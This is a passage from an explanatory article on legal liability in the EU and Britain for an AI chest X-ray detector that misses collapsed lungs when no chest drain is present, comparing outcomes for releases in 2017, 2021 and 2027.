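| Does the cost of finding or fixing the defect matter? | No | Yes | Yes |
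| Is it an excuse that no competitor ran the test? | No | It helps, but is not decisive | It helps, but is not decisive |
| Is failing to test a fault in itself? | No, but it leaves the developer without evidence | Yes, if a reasonable developer would have tested | It can be, usually through a separate negligence claim |

### Britain

Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the European Commission challenged unsuccessfully. The Act rarely applies to a product such as the pneumothorax detector, because it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, announced in July 2025 that it would examine how the Act treats pure software.

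A British patient would therefore probably have to prove negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises a legal statement on harm caused by AI, published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. One of the statement's examples is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to notice. A detector that misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains has fitted that description since at least 2019.

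Under the statement, a court may also view the patient's evidence more favourably if the developer failed to keep information that would have settled a question. This gives British developers a reason to test and to keep the results, though a weaker one than they would have if they bore the burden of proof.

### The same detector released in 2017, 2021 and 2027

The release date affects which law applies and which knowledge counts. The table assumes the developer sells the detector in the EU near the end of each year, in a country that allows the defence. The 2027 column includes only work published by early December 2026.

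| | 2017 | 2021 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published warnings | Asthma rule in a pneumonia risk model (2015) | Also hospital tags (2018), chest drains (2019) and COVID-19 detectors (2021) | Also reliance on drains in several newer models |
| Explanation methods | Gradient maps, occlusion, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP | Also TCAV, SpRAy and counterfactual images | Also visual concept ranking and sparse autoencoders |
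| Ordinary tests | Error review, subgroup results, external validation | The same, with a published example for drains | Also public drain labels and realistic edits of X-rays |
| Liability law | 1985 directive | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
| Knowledge counts until | The product enters circulation | The product enters circulation | The developer loses control of it |
| Chance of a successful defence for drains | Possible, but doubtful | Very small | Almost none |

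For the 2017 release, the woman first has to show that the 1985 directive covers the detector. The directive does not mention software, and lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. She also has to address the European Court of Justice's 2021 Krone ruling. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a severe reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

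Some lawyers conclude that the directive excludes products that only provide information. Van Staalduinen replies that clinical software generates advice, rather than merely carrying it as a newspaper does. Medical alarms also only provide information, yet few lawyers doubt that product liability covers them.

If the woman gets past this stage, the developer can argue that nobody had a reason to check for drains in 2017, because the drain study was still two years away. Her lawyers would have to look for earlier warnings, and one accessible warning could be enough. They could also point to the asthma rule, which had already shown that a patient's treatment can mislead a model.

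The claimants' best argument is that the 2019 discovery required no new technology, only a radiologist's labels and a standard score, so a developer could have made it in 2017. This argument is probably stronger than the developer's, although a court that follows Whittaker's view might disagree. Claimants also have little time, because claims under the 1985 directive expire ten years after the producer put the product into circulation.

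The problem was a known risk by late 2021 because the drain study had been published. Seah and colleagues had also reported how a commercial detector performed on patients without drains, so a developer could hardly claim that this test was beyond the state of the art. The woman would still have to overcome the dispute over software, but not the defence.

The 2024 directive removes that obstacle for a detector released in 2027, because it expressly covers software. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply to medical devices then, but this doesn't help the developer, because the defence depends on what people could discover, not on what regulators required. The defence has no realistic chance of succeeding for a defect involving drains.

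The defence could still matter in 2027 if the detector relied on a cue that no researcher had described. The developer would have to show that error review, subgroup results and the search methods of the time would all have missed the cue. It would also have to follow new research for as long as it could update the product. If a later paper described the same cue in a competitor's detector, the developer would need to test its own detector promptly, because the defence would probably not cover patients injured after the paper was published.

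If a hospital is still using the 2017 detector in 2027, the 1985 directive normally still applies, so research published since 2017 would not count against the defence. But the woman could bring a negligence claim based on what the developer did later, for example if it read the 2019 study and never warned the hospital. If the developer substantially modified the detector in 2027, she could also argue that the modified version is a new product under the 2024 directive.
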